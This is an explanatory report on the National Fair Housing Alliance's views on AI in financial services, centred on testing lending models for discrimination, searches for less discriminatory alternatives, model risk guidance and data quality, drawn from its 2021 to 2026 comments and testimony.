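# The National Fair Housing Alliance's 2024 Comments to the US Treasury on AI in Financial Services

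## Treasury's request, the Alliance and the law on lending discrimination

On 12 June 2024 the US Department of the Treasury issued a request for information (RFI) on how financial companies were using artificial intelligence (AI), what they hoped to gain from it and whom it might hurt. An RFI is a public notice in which an agency asks for comments on set questions; it does not create a rule. Comments were due by 12 August. Three years earlier, the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a civil rights organisation that works against discrimination in housing and lending, had led a joint letter to five federal regulators that were asking much the same thing.

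In its *Request for Information on Uses, Opportunities, and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the U.S. Department of the Treasury invited answers from companies that provide financial services, the people who use them, consumer and small business advocates, academics and nonprofits. It used the definition of AI in President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which covers machine-based systems that, for objectives people set, make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. Treasury read this broadly enough to include both chatbots and statistical models that predict whether a borrower will repay. "Financial institutions" meant any company that provides or facilitates financial products or services, including banks, credit unions, insurers, financial technology ("fintech") companies and money transmitters. "Impacted entities" meant anyone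 affected by those companies' use of AI, including consumers, investors and regulators.

There were nineteen questions. Four dealt with current uses of AI, thirteen with opportunities and risks, and the last two with what government should do next. For a fair housing group the heart of it was questions 6 to 11:

- Question 6 asked whether firms build their own models or get them from vendors or open-source code, and what risks follow.
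- Question 7 covered risk management, testing and explainability, which Treasury defined as the ability to understand a model's output and decisions.
- Question 8 was about input data: how firms check its quality, and whether they use "alternative data" that credit files usually lack, such as rent payments or account balances.
- Question 9 asked about harm to low-income and underserved consumers, including predatory targeting and manipulative interface design.
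- Question 10 asked how firms find and deal with possible discrimination, and whether fair lending requirements should reach services other than loans, such as bank accounts.
- Question 11 turned to data privacy.

Treasury's Question 5 asked for evidence that AI had improved fair lending, and Question 18 asked for suggested changes to legislation, regulation or supervision.

Most of these questions ask what financial institutions do, which an advocacy group can't answer from its own records. The Alliance could more readily address the parts that asked what the rules should be, especially in questions 10 and 18. Treasury needed little persuading that there was a problem. In its notice, it cited its own 2022 report, which had warned that models can perpetuate discrimination by learning from data that reflect historical bias. It also cited research suggesting that carefully designed models can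 reduce bias, including a study of fintech lending by Robert Bartlett and colleagues. The study found smaller racial gaps in interest rates among fintech lenders, but these lenders still charged Black and Latino borrowers 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more than otherwise equivalent borrowers, or about $237 in the first year of a $300,000 mortgage.

### Why a fair housing group employs engineers

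The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) was founded in 1988. In its *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), a letter to the White House science office, NFHA describes itself as the trade association for over 170 fair housing organisations and individuals. It lobbies, trains, advises and brings legal complaints, and this legal work shapes how it thinks about software. In 2019 NFHA and several other groups settled a case with Facebook over bias in the company's advertising platform. In May 2024, a month before Treasury's notice, it joined two Pennsylvania groups in a complaint against a tenant screening company whose software restricted access for people who pay rent with housing vouchers. The parties settled that case in July 2026.

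The National Fair Housing Alliance was interested in automated decisions before the current wave of AI. According to its *Our Programs* page, it worked from the start on credit scoring, insurance scoring, underwriting and pricing models. Its leaders concluded from the Facebook litigation that they needed their own technical staff, and they set up a Responsible AI Lab, headed by the research scientist Michael Akinwumi. This was sensible for an enforcement group, because finding out how a model treats different applicants takes people who can test it. Applicants may suspect why a loan officer turned them down, but they usually have no way of knowing how a model treats others.

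The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) lists both engineering and advocacy among the lab's work on its *Research* page. The lab's staff entered a federal contest on telling machine-written text from human text, checked property descriptions from seven large language models for bias, and studied mortgage underwriting and pricing with the company FairPlay AI. In 2022 NFHA published Purpose, Process and Monitoring (PPM), a framework for auditing algorithms in housing and lending. In 2026 the lab used four language models to sort the public comments on a federal fair lending rule, found significant opposition, and recommended that the agency withdraw the rule. NFHA was suing over the rule at the time. The lab's findings are often well informed, but they should be read as coming from an interested party, like those of a litigant's expert.

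### What can be established about the 2024 letter

It is unconfirmed whether NFHA answered Treasury's 2024 request, or what any such letter said. In Treasury's report on the responses, *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services*, Jensen and Laxton (2024) count 103 comment letters but name only one respondent, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). NFHA wrote to Representative Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, on 14 August 2026. That letter, *Request for Information on AI Risks and Modernization in Financial Services* (2026), ends with a long list of NFHA's earlier work on AI, which does not include a 2024 letter to Treasury.

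That absence is weak evidence, because the same list leaves out testimony that NFHA's president, Lisa Rice, gave to Congress in 2024. A second hint points the same way, though. In March 2025, seven months after Treasury's deadline, NFHA referred the White House to a "previously submitted comment letter", which was the one from 2021. If a copy of the 2024 letter does surface, it will most likely be on the regulations.gov docket, where Treasury said it would post comments, or on the lab's page of comment letters.

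Although NFHA's comment letter is missing, its position in mid-2024 can still be recovered from other documents of the period. The closest in date is Rice (2024), *AI Innovation Explored*, written testimony to the House Financial Services Committee dated 23 July, twenty days before comments closed. Its opening heading calls AI "the New Civil and Human Rights Frontier". Rice (2024) had also testified to the Senate on 31 January, crediting AI with saving costs across housing and finance and citing the PPM framework in the same passage. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Request for Information on Financial Inclusion* (2024), sent to Treasury on 20 February, answered an earlier notice about a national strategy for financial inclusion, in which AI was one topic among several. It is therefore not the missing letter, although it looks like it.

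All of these draw on two texts from 2021, which NFHA was still citing as authority for its views in August 2026. A 2024 letter would therefore probably have argued along the same lines, but this doesn't show that one did.

### The 2021 letter and the Brookings agenda

Five agencies jointly issued the earlier request on 31 March 2021: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks; the Federal Reserve; the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC); the National Credit Union Administration; and the CFPB. They asked how financial institutions were using AI, including machine learning. These agencies were better placed to act on the responses than Treasury would be in 2024, because they supervise lenders and can write rules and guidance for them, whereas much of what Treasury could do was make recommendations.

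In slides dated 17 June 2021, two weeks before the joint letter, the National Fair Housing Alliance (2021) divided the risks of AI into data risks, model risks and outcome risks. A lender may have too little data on some groups, for instance, because people of colour are disproportionately missing from credit records. Plentiful data may also reflect past discrimination, as when appraisers value homes in Black neighbourhoods below homes in mostly white ones.

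A coalition submitted the letter on 1 July 2021, with a core group of organisations leading and others signing on. The Woodstock Institute, which signed, lists eleven leaders on its *Comment Letters* page: NFHA, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, Upturn, AI Blindspots, FinRegLab, the Tech Equity Collaborative, FairPlay AI, the statistical consultancy BLDS and the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax. Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, then made a shortened version.

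Lawyers and statisticians who work on fair lending helped write the letter. They know what lenders can do, which gives it more practical weight than a statement of principle from advocates alone. But lenders pay contributing firms such as FairPlay AI and BLDS to look for bias in models, and stricter expectations about testing would bring those firms business.

The 2021 letter's position on adverse action notices has not changed. Federal rules require a lender to send these notices, which state the specific reasons for turning an applicant down. In 2026 the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) cited the letter for the view that using a complicated model doesn't excuse a lender from giving accurate reasons. NFHA has summarised the letter more loosely elsewhere. In March 2025 it told the White House that the letter had "underscored" what any comprehensive AI Action Plan must contain, including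 standard criteria for testing and regular independent audits. No such plan was under discussion in 2021, so this is best read as NFHA's 2025 advice, with the older letter cited in support.

The shorter successor came in December 2021, when the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, published *An AI Fair Lending Policy Agenda for the Federal Financial Regulators*. Its five authors included Akinwumi and Rice. They granted that AI can make lending more efficient and more accurate, and argued that it can also amplify the bias already in the data. By the summary on the National Fair Housing Alliance's research page, their recommendations fall into five groups. Regulators should:

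1. set clear expectations for how lenders test models for discrimination;
2. clarify the search for less discriminatory alternatives, meaning different models or policies that meet the same business need with a smaller disparity;
3. broaden the guidance on model risk management;
4. give guidance on models that lenders get from third parties;
5. improve data transparency and research.

In four of the five proposals, the Alliance asks regulators to say more clearly what they expect of lenders. None of the five, as summarised, requires a new statute from Congress. The agenda is based on the view that existing law is broadly adequate and that supervisors should apply it to models more precisely. The programme is modest and also vulnerable, because later officials can withdraw the guidance.

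### The law the argument rests on

The two main statutes against lending discrimination, together called the fair lending laws, are the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and the Fair Housing Act. ECOA forbids discrimination in all credit, including mortgages, credit cards and business loans, based on traits including race, sex, religion, national origin, age and marital status. The Fair Housing Act forbids discrimination in housing, including mortgage lending, and its protected traits also include disability and having children. Mortgage lenders must obey both laws, and an individual can sue under either one without waiting for an agency to act. Neither law makes an exception for software. Jensen and Laxton report that the CFPB, in its own response to Treasury's request, explained that these laws are technology-neutral.

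A lender can break fair lending laws in two main ways. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected trait. For example, a lender might quote a Black couple a higher rate than a white couple with the same income, debts and credit history, because they are Black. Disparate impact means that a rule that is neutral on its face causes unjustified harm to a protected group. Suppose a bank refuses all mortgages under $100,000, and so turns away more buyers in Black neighbourhoods where houses sell for less. The policy has a disparate impact unless a legitimate business need justifies it. Even then, the bank can lose if another policy would have met the same need with less harm.

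Disparate impact matters most for AI. Few lenders would deliberately give a model an applicant's race, but a model can reach a similar result by relying on facts that correlate with race, such as where a person lives. This can happen without anyone at the lender intending or noticing it. Disparate treatment is hard to prove in such a case, whereas a disparate impact claim starts from the model's results, which anyone with the right data can measure.

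The law on disparate impact is now in dispute. Courts have accepted disparate impact claims for decades, and in 2015 the Supreme Court upheld them under the Fair Housing Act. In January 2026 HUD, the federal housing department, proposed to remove its disparate impact regulations and leave the question to the courts. In April the CFPB removed the references to disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements ECOA. NFHA sued over this rule. Neither step changes the wording of the statutes. Both agencies' regulations still recognised the doctrine when NFHA and its partners wrote in 2021 and when Treasury asked its questions in 2024.

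Banks are also subject to guidance on model risk management, the controls they use to catch harm from models that are wrong or that staff misuse. This guidance was not originally about civil rights. The Federal Reserve and the Comptroller of the Currency issued it in April 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's summary, it covers how a bank develops a model, validates it, monitors it in use, compares its predictions with what happened, and decides who is responsible for it. Banks need to validate models from outside vendors too.

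The guidance would appeal to NFHA because a bank that already has staff checking whether a model predicts defaults correctly could have them also check which applicants it turns away. But in 2024 Treasury warned that the principles, though written for any technology, might not fit certain AI models. The guidance also applied only to banking organisations, so a fintech lender outside the banking system could use the same kind of model without following it.

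## Testing lending models for discrimination

NFHA argues that past discrimination has shaped the records lenders use to judge borrowers. A model trained on those records can reproduce the discrimination without using race, because other facts about borrowers stand in for it. It adds that developers can usually build many models that predict repayment about equally well, and that some of these produce smaller racial gaps than others. It concludes that a lender should look for the least discriminatory model that meets its needs.

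The argument depends mostly on the claim about equally good models. Without it, a lender could reply that it can't predict defaults accurately without racial gaps.

### How a model can discriminate without using race

In the July 2024 testimony, Rice described how discrimination affects credit data. When a lender unfairly rejects applicants, they have to apply elsewhere, and each application adds an inquiry to their credit file, which lowers their score. Predatory lenders also steered creditworthy people of colour into subprime loans with abusive terms. More of those borrowers then faced debt collectors, and the collections went into their files. So even if the files are accurate, they partly reflect how lenders behaved.

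Credit files mostly leave out rent payments, which Rice said are highly predictive of whether someone will pay a mortgage. A model without this information will underrate some good borrowers, and a lender that adds it can be fairer and make more money. But discrimination has also left many families with less wealth, and people with fewer savings may in fact be more likely to default. Even a perfectly accurate model would turn more of them away. NFHA's argument is much easier to make about unreported rent than about low savings, where fairness may cost the lender money.

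The coalition's letter *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) defines a proxy as a variable whose predictive value comes solely or largely from its correlation with a protected trait, such as race. Correlation alone doesn't make a variable a proxy. Income, for example, is correlated with race, but it also helps predict which of two white applicants will repay. The coalition thought that using a proxy could even count as disparate treatment, and added that nobody can easily check for proxies in a model they can't interpret.

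The main example in the comments was Upstart, an online lending platform that grouped colleges partly by the average admission test scores of their incoming students. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center warned that Upstart's use of education data could harm borrowers of colour. Upstart then dropped the test scores, adjusted how its model treated colleges that serve minority students, and agreed to have a civil rights law firm monitor its lending. Nobody had to show that Upstart intended harm, and the company could make the changes without giving up its model.

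### Where the search for alternatives fits in the law

A disparate impact claim has three steps, which Rice set out for Congress:

1. A policy that is neutral on its face disproportionately harms a protected group.
2. If the policy doesn't advance a legitimate interest, it is unlawful.
3. If it does, it is still unlawful when a less discriminatory alternative (LDA) would serve the same interest.

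Rice said that a disparity alone doesn't make a lender liable, and that lenders needn't sacrifice legitimate business needs. Rice gave the example of a mortgage model that counts an applicant's arrest record. Counting arrests would hurt people of colour, whom the police arrest more often, and wouldn't help predict default, so the lender would have no business reason to do it. Most real models do predict default, at least roughly, so disputes about them will tend to depend on whether a fairer model was available, which a lender finds out through an LDA search.

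In court, the person suing normally has to identify a less discriminatory alternative to the lender's model, which is hard because only the lender can easily retrain it. NFHA has done this at least once, in a case against the insurer Prudential in the early 2000s. It alleged that a scoring system caused Black homeowners to be charged more than their risk justified, and its expert devised a less discriminatory version.

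NFHA is inconsistent about whether the "L" in LDA stands for "less" or "least". Rice used "less" in her testimony. In the 2021 letter, the coalition described a policy as unlawful if it is not the "least discriminatory means" of advancing the lender's interest, and NFHA wrote "least" again in 2026. The difference matters in practice because someone can show that one model is less discriminatory than another by building both, but a lender can hardly prove that it has found the least discriminatory of an unlimited number of possible models.

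### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 white people and 1,000 Black people apply for a loan. Model A approves 60% of the white applicants and 42% of the Black applicants. Model B approves 60% and 50%. Model A's predictions of whether an applicant would repay are correct 80.0% of the time, and model B's are correct 79.8% of the time.

The adverse impact ratio, here the Black approval rate divided by the white approval rate, is 0.70 for model A and 0.83 for model B. National Mortgage Professional's *Fair Lending* points out that lending analysts borrowed this measure from employment. A ratio below 0.80 is a common warning sign in employment cases, but lending law has no equivalent threshold.

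The ratio measures the size of a gap but doesn't explain it. The Black applicants might have had lower incomes or larger debts, or the model might have relied on a proxy for race. Studies of real applications can have the same limit. HousingWire's *Study reveals alarming inequality trend for Black, Native American borrowers* reports that FairPlay AI studied more than 350 million mortgage applications from 1990 to 2021 and concluded that mortgage fairness for these borrowers was no better than 30 years earlier. That is good evidence that gaps persist, but it doesn't show how much of them comes from discrimination by lenders.

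In law, model A's ratio of 0.70 would only help to establish the disparity. Model B poses a greater legal risk to the lender, because if it serves the lender's needs as well as model A does, the lender will struggle to explain why it uses model A. Switching to model B doesn't guarantee safety either, because someone may later find an even fairer model C.

### How developers look for a fairer model

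The coalition described several ways to search in the 2021 letter. They differ mainly in when they need information about applicants' race or other protected traits:

| Method | What the developer does | When it needs protected-class data | Drawback or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the cutoff | Changes the score an applicant needs for approval | To measure the result | Works best when many applicants of colour fall just short |
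| Feature selection | Drops variables that drive the disparity and adds others | To measure the result | Other variables must predict well enough |
| Changing the model | Tries another type of model or other settings | To measure the result | The number of options has no natural limit |
| Pre-processing | Corrects bias in the training data | During training | Legal position unclear |
| In-processing | Trains for accuracy within a fairness constraint | During training | May mean replacing a model already in use |
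| Post-processing | Adjusts the finished model's outputs | Often when scoring real applicants | Can cost more accuracy and raise concerns under ECOA |

Lenders had been using feature selection for decades, long before machine learning. These methods produce a set of candidate models, and someone at the lender has to choose among them by deciding how much fairness to trade for how much profit. The coalition considered these choices manageable and noted that many lenders already had internal guidelines for making them, but it wanted public guidance too.

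### What NFHA asked for in 2021, 2024 and 2026

In 2021 the coalition mostly wanted regulators to set out clear expectations. It asked the five agencies for a policy statement under which lenders would test models throughout their life, document the alternatives they had considered, and have people independent of the model's development do the assessment. It also asked the agencies to explain their own methods and confirm that a lender's self-assessment must include an analysis of less discriminatory alternatives (LDAs).

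Banks already decide how much worse a model may perform on fresh data than on the data used to build it. The coalition argued that, at a minimum, a bank should switch to a fairer model if doing so reduces performance by no more than that limit. This is a clever proposal because it holds the bank to its own standard. A bank could set a very strict limit to avoid switching, but then its own models would fail to meet it more often.

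Three years later, Rice told Congress that the agencies still hadn't issued guidance. Rice again asked the agencies to clarify which testing methods were acceptable, but also wanted legislation requiring companies to search regularly for LDAs and replace discriminatory systems with fairer ones. The change is partly due to the audience, since Congress writes statutes and agencies write guidance. Still, a duty to replace a model is much stronger than a duty to document the alternatives. Rice's proposed legislation also had no equivalent of the 2021 tolerance rule, so it didn't specify how large an improvement would trigger the duty or what it could cost the lender.

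In August 2026 the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) asked Congress and regulators to use its PPM framework. An auditor following PPM would check that the chosen model is the least discriminatory one that meets its design objective. NFHA also called independent audits essential both before and after a lender deploys a model.

### Evidence that fairer models exist

*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) gives evidence on how often a model B can be found. Researchers trained several types of model repeatedly on public datasets and compared the versions. Disparities varied a lot between versions, but accuracy didn't. For almost every combination of model and dataset, the most and least accurate versions were less than 5% apart.

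The biggest exception was for random forests (models that combine the results of many decision trees) trained on the federal government's mortgage application data. Choosing the version with the smallest disparity could reduce accuracy by about 5%. This exception is awkward for a fair housing group, since mortgages are its main concern. The researchers also warned that lenders have far more data, and perhaps more informative variables, so results in industry may differ, though it isn't obvious in which direction.

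*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), a paper from NFHA's own lab by Samad, Akinwumi, Khan and colleagues, tests a "horizontal LDA search", in which a developer compares fairness and accuracy across different types of model. The search is meant for organisations with limited resources, and for developers put off by the theoretically infinite number of models they could try. It is a sensible place to start. But if disparities vary widely even when a developer retrains the same type of model, a comparison between types will miss many of the fairer versions. The search can find a less discriminatory model, but can't show that no fairer one exists.

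The most direct evidence on mortgages comes from *Unlocking Fairness* (2024), a joint study by the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and FairPlay AI. FairPlay's data scientists built models for underwriting (deciding whom to approve) and pricing, while NFHA's staff managed the project and used PPM to review the code and mathematics. The models used distribution matching, an in-processing method that constrains a model during training so that its outputs for a protected group are distributed much like its outputs for a comparison group. Two groups can have the same average score but very different numbers of people above the cutoff, so matching the averages wouldn't be enough.

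On the lab's research page, the National Fair Housing Alliance reports that the method narrowed the gaps between white borrowers and Black or Hispanic borrowers by up to 13% in underwriting and 20% in pricing, with no loss of accuracy. These are the best results rather than typical ones, and they are fairly modest. In the invented example, a 13% cut would shrink model A's gap from 18 percentage points to just under 16.

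NFHA described the findings as preliminary and recommended repeating the work with richer data. But its press release, *New Report Outlines Method for Improving Mortgage Fairness* (2024), opens by claiming that such techniques "can eliminate bias in mortgage underwriting without compromising accuracy", which a 13% reduction doesn't support. FairPlay also had a commercial interest in the result, and NFHA was both its partner in the study and its reviewer. The study is a reason to try the method on a lender's full data, but it doesn't establish what lenders would achieve.

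### Does a fairer model cost the lender money?

In comments that the National Fair Housing Alliance (2024) released with the study, Akinwumi argued that lenders often wrongly cite a trade-off between fairness and performance as a reason not to search for fairer models, and that the study had reduced disparities without undercutting accuracy or profitability.

However, models with nearly equal accuracy can differ in profitability. Suppose that models A and B treat white applicants identically, but model B approves 80 more Black applicants. Model B gains a correct prediction for each of them who repays and loses one for each who defaults, so if overall accuracy barely changes, about half of the 80 must default (42 with the figures above). Lenders usually lose more on a default than they earn on a repaid loan, so this lender could reasonably reject model B despite its nearly equal accuracy.

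Accuracy figures alone can't show that an alternative model meets a lender's needs, so a lender comparing models should also look at expected losses and profits. This doesn't defeat NFHA's argument, because some alternatives will pass that test too, particularly when a lender adds useful data such as rent payments.

Lending models are also hard to test because lenders learn whether applicants repay only if they approve the loan. *Measuring Fairness*, for example, matched confidential mortgage application data to servicing records to follow approved loans over time. No such records exist for the applicants whom lenders rejected, who are the people a fairer model might approve.

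### Choosing a measure of fairness

The adverse impact ratio is only one way to compare groups. Suppose that 700 of the 1,000 white applicants in the example would repay, and 600 of the 1,000 Black applicants. (These default rates are unrealistically high, to keep the arithmetic simple.) Here are three measures, using figures consistent with the accuracy rates above:

| Measure | White applicants, either model | Black applicants, model A | Black applicants, model B |
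|---|---|---|---|
| Share approved | 60% | 42% | 50% |
| Share approved among those who would repay | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| Share of approved borrowers who default | 7% | 5% | 12% |

By the first two measures, model B is fairer, though still unequal. But under model A, approved Black borrowers default less often than white ones, which suggests that the model is too strict with Black applicants. They default more often under model B, which a critic could call too lenient. When groups have different underlying default rates, a lender generally can't equalise all three measures at once.

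Regulators have to choose a fairness metric, because telling lenders to be fair doesn't specify one. The coalition's request that agencies publish their metrics was therefore one of its more useful ones, even though it left the choice of metric to the agencies. Disparate impact law suggests comparing outcomes such as approvals first, and then asking whether the lender's business reason holds up, which is when default rates would be considered.

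### Using race to reduce racial gaps

To test for a racial disparity, a lender has to know or estimate its applicants' race. Mortgage lenders collect this information under federal law. For most other loans, Regulation B has generally barred lenders from asking, so testers usually estimate race from names and addresses, which introduces errors.

Using protected-class data to build a model is more contentious. A critic could argue that a lender commits disparate treatment if it considers race to change who gets a loan. The coalition acknowledged in 2021 that there was no regulatory guidance on this. It saw a strong policy case for allowing the data in training when the purpose is to treat historically disadvantaged groups better, as long as the finished model doesn't use it to score anyone.

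Lenders can avoid much of the legal risk by selecting features or trying different settings, because they then need data on group membership only to measure the results. The same is true of the lab's search across model families. Distribution matching, which produced NFHA's most quotable figures, is one of the more legally exposed methods because the developer needs to know who belongs to which group while training the model.

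### Are lenders obliged to search?

Advocates have tended to say that the law already requires LDA searches, but they have also asked regulators to explain what the law requires. In its own 2021 comment to the agencies, the National Community Reinvestment Coalition (NCRC) asked for guidance on how and when lenders can find LDAs. In June 2024, the Consumer Federation of America and Consumer Reports wrote to the head of the CFPB about an "urgent need for regulatory clarity and certainty" on the subject, according to Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence in Consumer Lending*.

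These positions are hard to reconcile because both the duty to search for fairer alternatives and the method for doing so are unclear. Under the three-step test, a lender can lose because a fairer alternative exists, whether or not it looked for one. This gives lenders a good reason to search but doesn't require them to, which is presumably why Rice asked Congress for a rule that would. The federal retreat from disparate impact in 2025 and 2026 has weakened even that incentive.

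Some lenders told advocates that testing a model already in use might create legal risk, since a bad result would be evidence against them. The coalition replied that avoiding tests for this reason leaves potentially discriminatory models in place and is itself a weakness in a lender's compliance system. It also suggested that regulators consider the quality of a lender's testing when they deal with violations. This would help a bit, but it would do little to reassure a lender worried about private lawsuits.

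### Where lenders agree

Much of the industry already does some of what NFHA wants. According to the coalition's own account in 2021, many lenders, but not all, routinely tested their credit models for disparate impact before using them and at regular intervals afterwards, and searched for alternatives when they found it.

Some fintech companies have gone further and endorsed the legal argument. In September 2024 NCRC and a group of them wrote the *Joint Letter on Fair Lending and the Executive Order on AI*, about President Biden's order. It describes LDA searches as "required" under ECOA and the Fair Housing Act, and argues that AI makes them more efficient. It also criticises traditional underwriting for excluding people unnecessarily, citing CFPB research that 45 million Americans either have no usable credit history or lack enough recent information for a score. Upstart, whose model the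 coalition had criticised three years earlier, hosts a copy of the letter on its website.

It isn't surprising that these companies agree. They compete with lenders that rely on traditional credit scores, and they are already good at building and comparing many models, so a duty to search would cost them less than it would cost a small bank. But they would also have to comply with it, so their support isn't just marketing.

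## Model governance, data quality and explanations to applicants

Testing a model for disparities achieves little unless someone at the lender has to act on the results. In 2021 the coalition's main request on governance was for regulators to define "model risk" to include discriminatory or inequitable outcomes for consumers, as well as losses to the bank. A bank's own model checkers would then have had to look for unfairness as a defect in the model.

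### Redefining model risk

In their 2011 guidance on model risk, the Federal Reserve and the Comptroller of the Currency listed only harms to the bank: financial loss, poor business decisions and a damaged reputation.

Under the guidance, developers had to check that their data were accurate and relevant, and document their work. People with no stake in the model's approval then had to review it, a process the guidance called "effective challenge". These reviewers needed enough expertise to find the model's weaknesses and enough standing to get them fixed. According to the consultancy Management Solutions (2026), the guidance was addressed to every banking organisation the two agencies supervised, whatever its size.

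Suppose a bank's mortgage model predicts defaults well but rejects many reliable renters because it has no data on rent. Under the 2011 definition, a validator could reasonably approve the model, since the bank is missing some profit but isn't losing money on its loans. Under the coalition's definition, if the rejections fell mostly on a protected group, the validator would have to treat them as a model failure and could delay the launch.

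The new definition would matter most where a bank was unlikely to be caught discriminating. The old definition could already cover discrimination that was likely to lead to a lawsuit, because lawsuits cost money and hurt the bank's reputation. But rejected applicants rarely know how a model treated other people, so they may not know they have grounds to sue.

A stronger objection is that fair lending already has its own compliance process. Examiners follow fair lending procedures that the agencies revised in 2009. Under a 2016 rating system, they also assess banks' compliance management systems, which include policies, training, monitoring and complaint handling. Adding discrimination to model risk could duplicate this work and leave legal questions to statisticians. More people would also see the test results, and some lenders already worry that bad results could be used against them.

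The coalition argued that fair lending shouldn't be an afterthought, and wanted the agencies' own fair lending teams in every meeting about models. Involving them early seems right, because once a model is finished, a compliance officer can ask for small changes, but replacing the data or the outcome it predicts is expensive. It would be sensible for validators to run the tests and lawyers to judge the results, though this would duplicate some work.

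By July 2024, NFHA was no longer asking the agencies for a new definition of model risk. Rice repeated much of the 2021 passage on compliance systems almost word for word, but she argued that banks should control the risk of discriminatory outcomes under the existing guidance. She also cited a February 2022 bulletin on AI model risk from the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) that explicitly addressed fairness. With the bulletin, FHFA had moved toward the coalition's position, but it supervises Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy many US mortgages from lenders, and does not supervise banks.

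The bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. The OCC's bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), doesn't mention discrimination or fair lending. It says the new guidance will be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and that banks won't face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with it. Adding the coalition's definition to the guidance would therefore no longer achieve much of what the coalition wanted, because examiners couldn't criticize banks for ignoring it.

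The new guidance also leaves out generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. It still applies to other AI models, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes. The guidance therefore covers a conventional machine-learning model that scores mortgage applicants, but probably not a language model that summarises their bank statements. The agencies said they planned to ask the public about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

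The OCC also rescinded its 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, which the coalition had cited for the principle that a factor closely linked to a protected trait can act as a proxy for that trait. ECOA still forbids lenders to score people by race, but they no longer have that official guidance on how the ban applies to models.

### What goes wrong with the data

Good governance can't make up for a model's bad data. NFHA's complaints about data are that it leaves some people out, has biased labels, contains errors and changes over time.

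Rice told Congress that roughly a third of Black and Latino people have no credit score. Banks are concentrated in mostly white neighbourhoods, while payday lenders and cheque cashers are concentrated in communities of colour and often don't report on-time payments. Someone can therefore repay reliably for years and leave no record of it. A model with little data on such applicants can't easily distinguish good risks from bad ones.

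Automated valuation models, which estimate a home's price from recent sales, have a similar problem. Neighbourhoods of colour tend to have older, more varied houses that sell less often, so the models have fewer good comparisons. Rice reported that teams at an NFHA hackathon in June 2023 found some of these models were right only 15% of the time in Black communities. Rice didn't say how close an estimate had to be to count as right.

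A model also needs a label, the outcome it learns to predict. If the label comes from people's past decisions, the model learns to copy them, including any bias. Home appraisals are a good example, but it is hard to say how biased they are. In 2021 the coalition cited research that found homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods were valued 23% lower, after allowing for home and neighbourhood features. In 2024 Rice gave an average of 43%, and cited a study that put similar homes in similar white neighbourhoods nearly 250% higher, which would make the home in the Black neighbourhood worth less than a third as much. These figures can't all measure the same thing, so lenders have no agreed correction to apply.

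Lenders can avoid copying old loan decisions by predicting repayment instead of approval, though they only have repayment records for the people they approved.

Rice cited the CFPB's finding that tenant screening reports relied on outdated and erroneous data, and that tenants had no useful way to get mistakes corrected. A random error in one person's file does little harm to a model trained on millions of files, but it can get that person's application denied. Applicants therefore need a way to correct their own records, even when the training data has been cleaned.

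Finally, a model can work well on its training data and badly on new applicants. It may have learned quirks of the old data (overfitting), or the applicants may have changed (drift). A bank that trained its model on data from the suburbs might see both problems when it starts lending in a city.

### The remedies and their costs

NFHA has proposed several remedies, but has said much less about their costs:

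| Remedy | When NFHA proposed it | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Use rent payments or cash flow (money going in and out of a bank account) | 2021, and more strongly in 2024 | Borrowers reveal more about themselves, and late rent may count against them |
| Document datasets and archive training data | 2021 | Staff time, and a store of personal data to protect |
| Release anonymised loan records to researchers | 2021 and 2024 | Agencies must stop people from identifying borrowers |
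| Require consent and limit the data that firms collect | 2024 | Less data, with gaps where people opt out |
| Use privacy techniques such as differential privacy, which adds random noise | 2022 and 2024 | Lower accuracy, particularly for small groups |

Cash-flow data looks promising. Rice cited research suggesting that it can predict risk better than credit scores alone and widen access to credit. The research came from FinRegLab, which helped lead the 2021 letter, so it isn't independent support for the coalition's position. There was also some progress on rent data in October 2022, when the FHFA approved two new credit scores that can take rent, utility and phone payments into account.

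The coalition was more cautious about other alternative data than about bank account records, which at least show how an applicant handles money. In 2021 it warned that online searches, social media and the college someone attended could easily become proxies for protected traits, and that people might be unable to correct mistakes in that data.

On data quality, the coalition's 2021 recommendations were a joint policy statement from the agencies and more public research. The biggest change by 2024 was a call for consumers to control their data. Rice asked Congress to pass a law stating that consumers own their personal data and letting them decide how companies use it. She added that people who opt out of automated screening must not be excluded or treated unfairly as a result.

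Protecting applicants' privacy can conflict with collecting representative data. If more people from one group withhold their data, the model will have less data on that group, which is the problem NFHA started with. Rice said that privacy rules must leave room for compliance work and research, but she didn't say whether privacy or testing should take priority when an applicant refuses to share information that a fairness test needs, such as race.

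### Auditing a mortgage model from start to finish

*Purpose, Process, and Monitoring* (PPM), by Akinwumi, Rice and Sharma (2022), explains how an auditor should look for these problems. It builds on the 2011 guidance, a draft on AI bias from the federal standards institute NIST, and a common industry outline for data projects. Suppose a bank wants a model to decide which mortgage applicants to approve, and hires an auditor who follows PPM.

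At the purpose stage, the auditor asks what the bank is trying to achieve and whose interests it serves. A model that minimises defaults may rank applicants differently from one that maximises profit, because a risky borrower who pays a high rate can earn the bank more than a safe one. The auditor also asks how well the data represent each protected group, where the bank will set the cutoff, and how it will measure accuracy and fairness. Settling the measures early makes it harder for the bank to choose whichever ones make the model look best later. The auditor may conclude that the model is too harmful to build.

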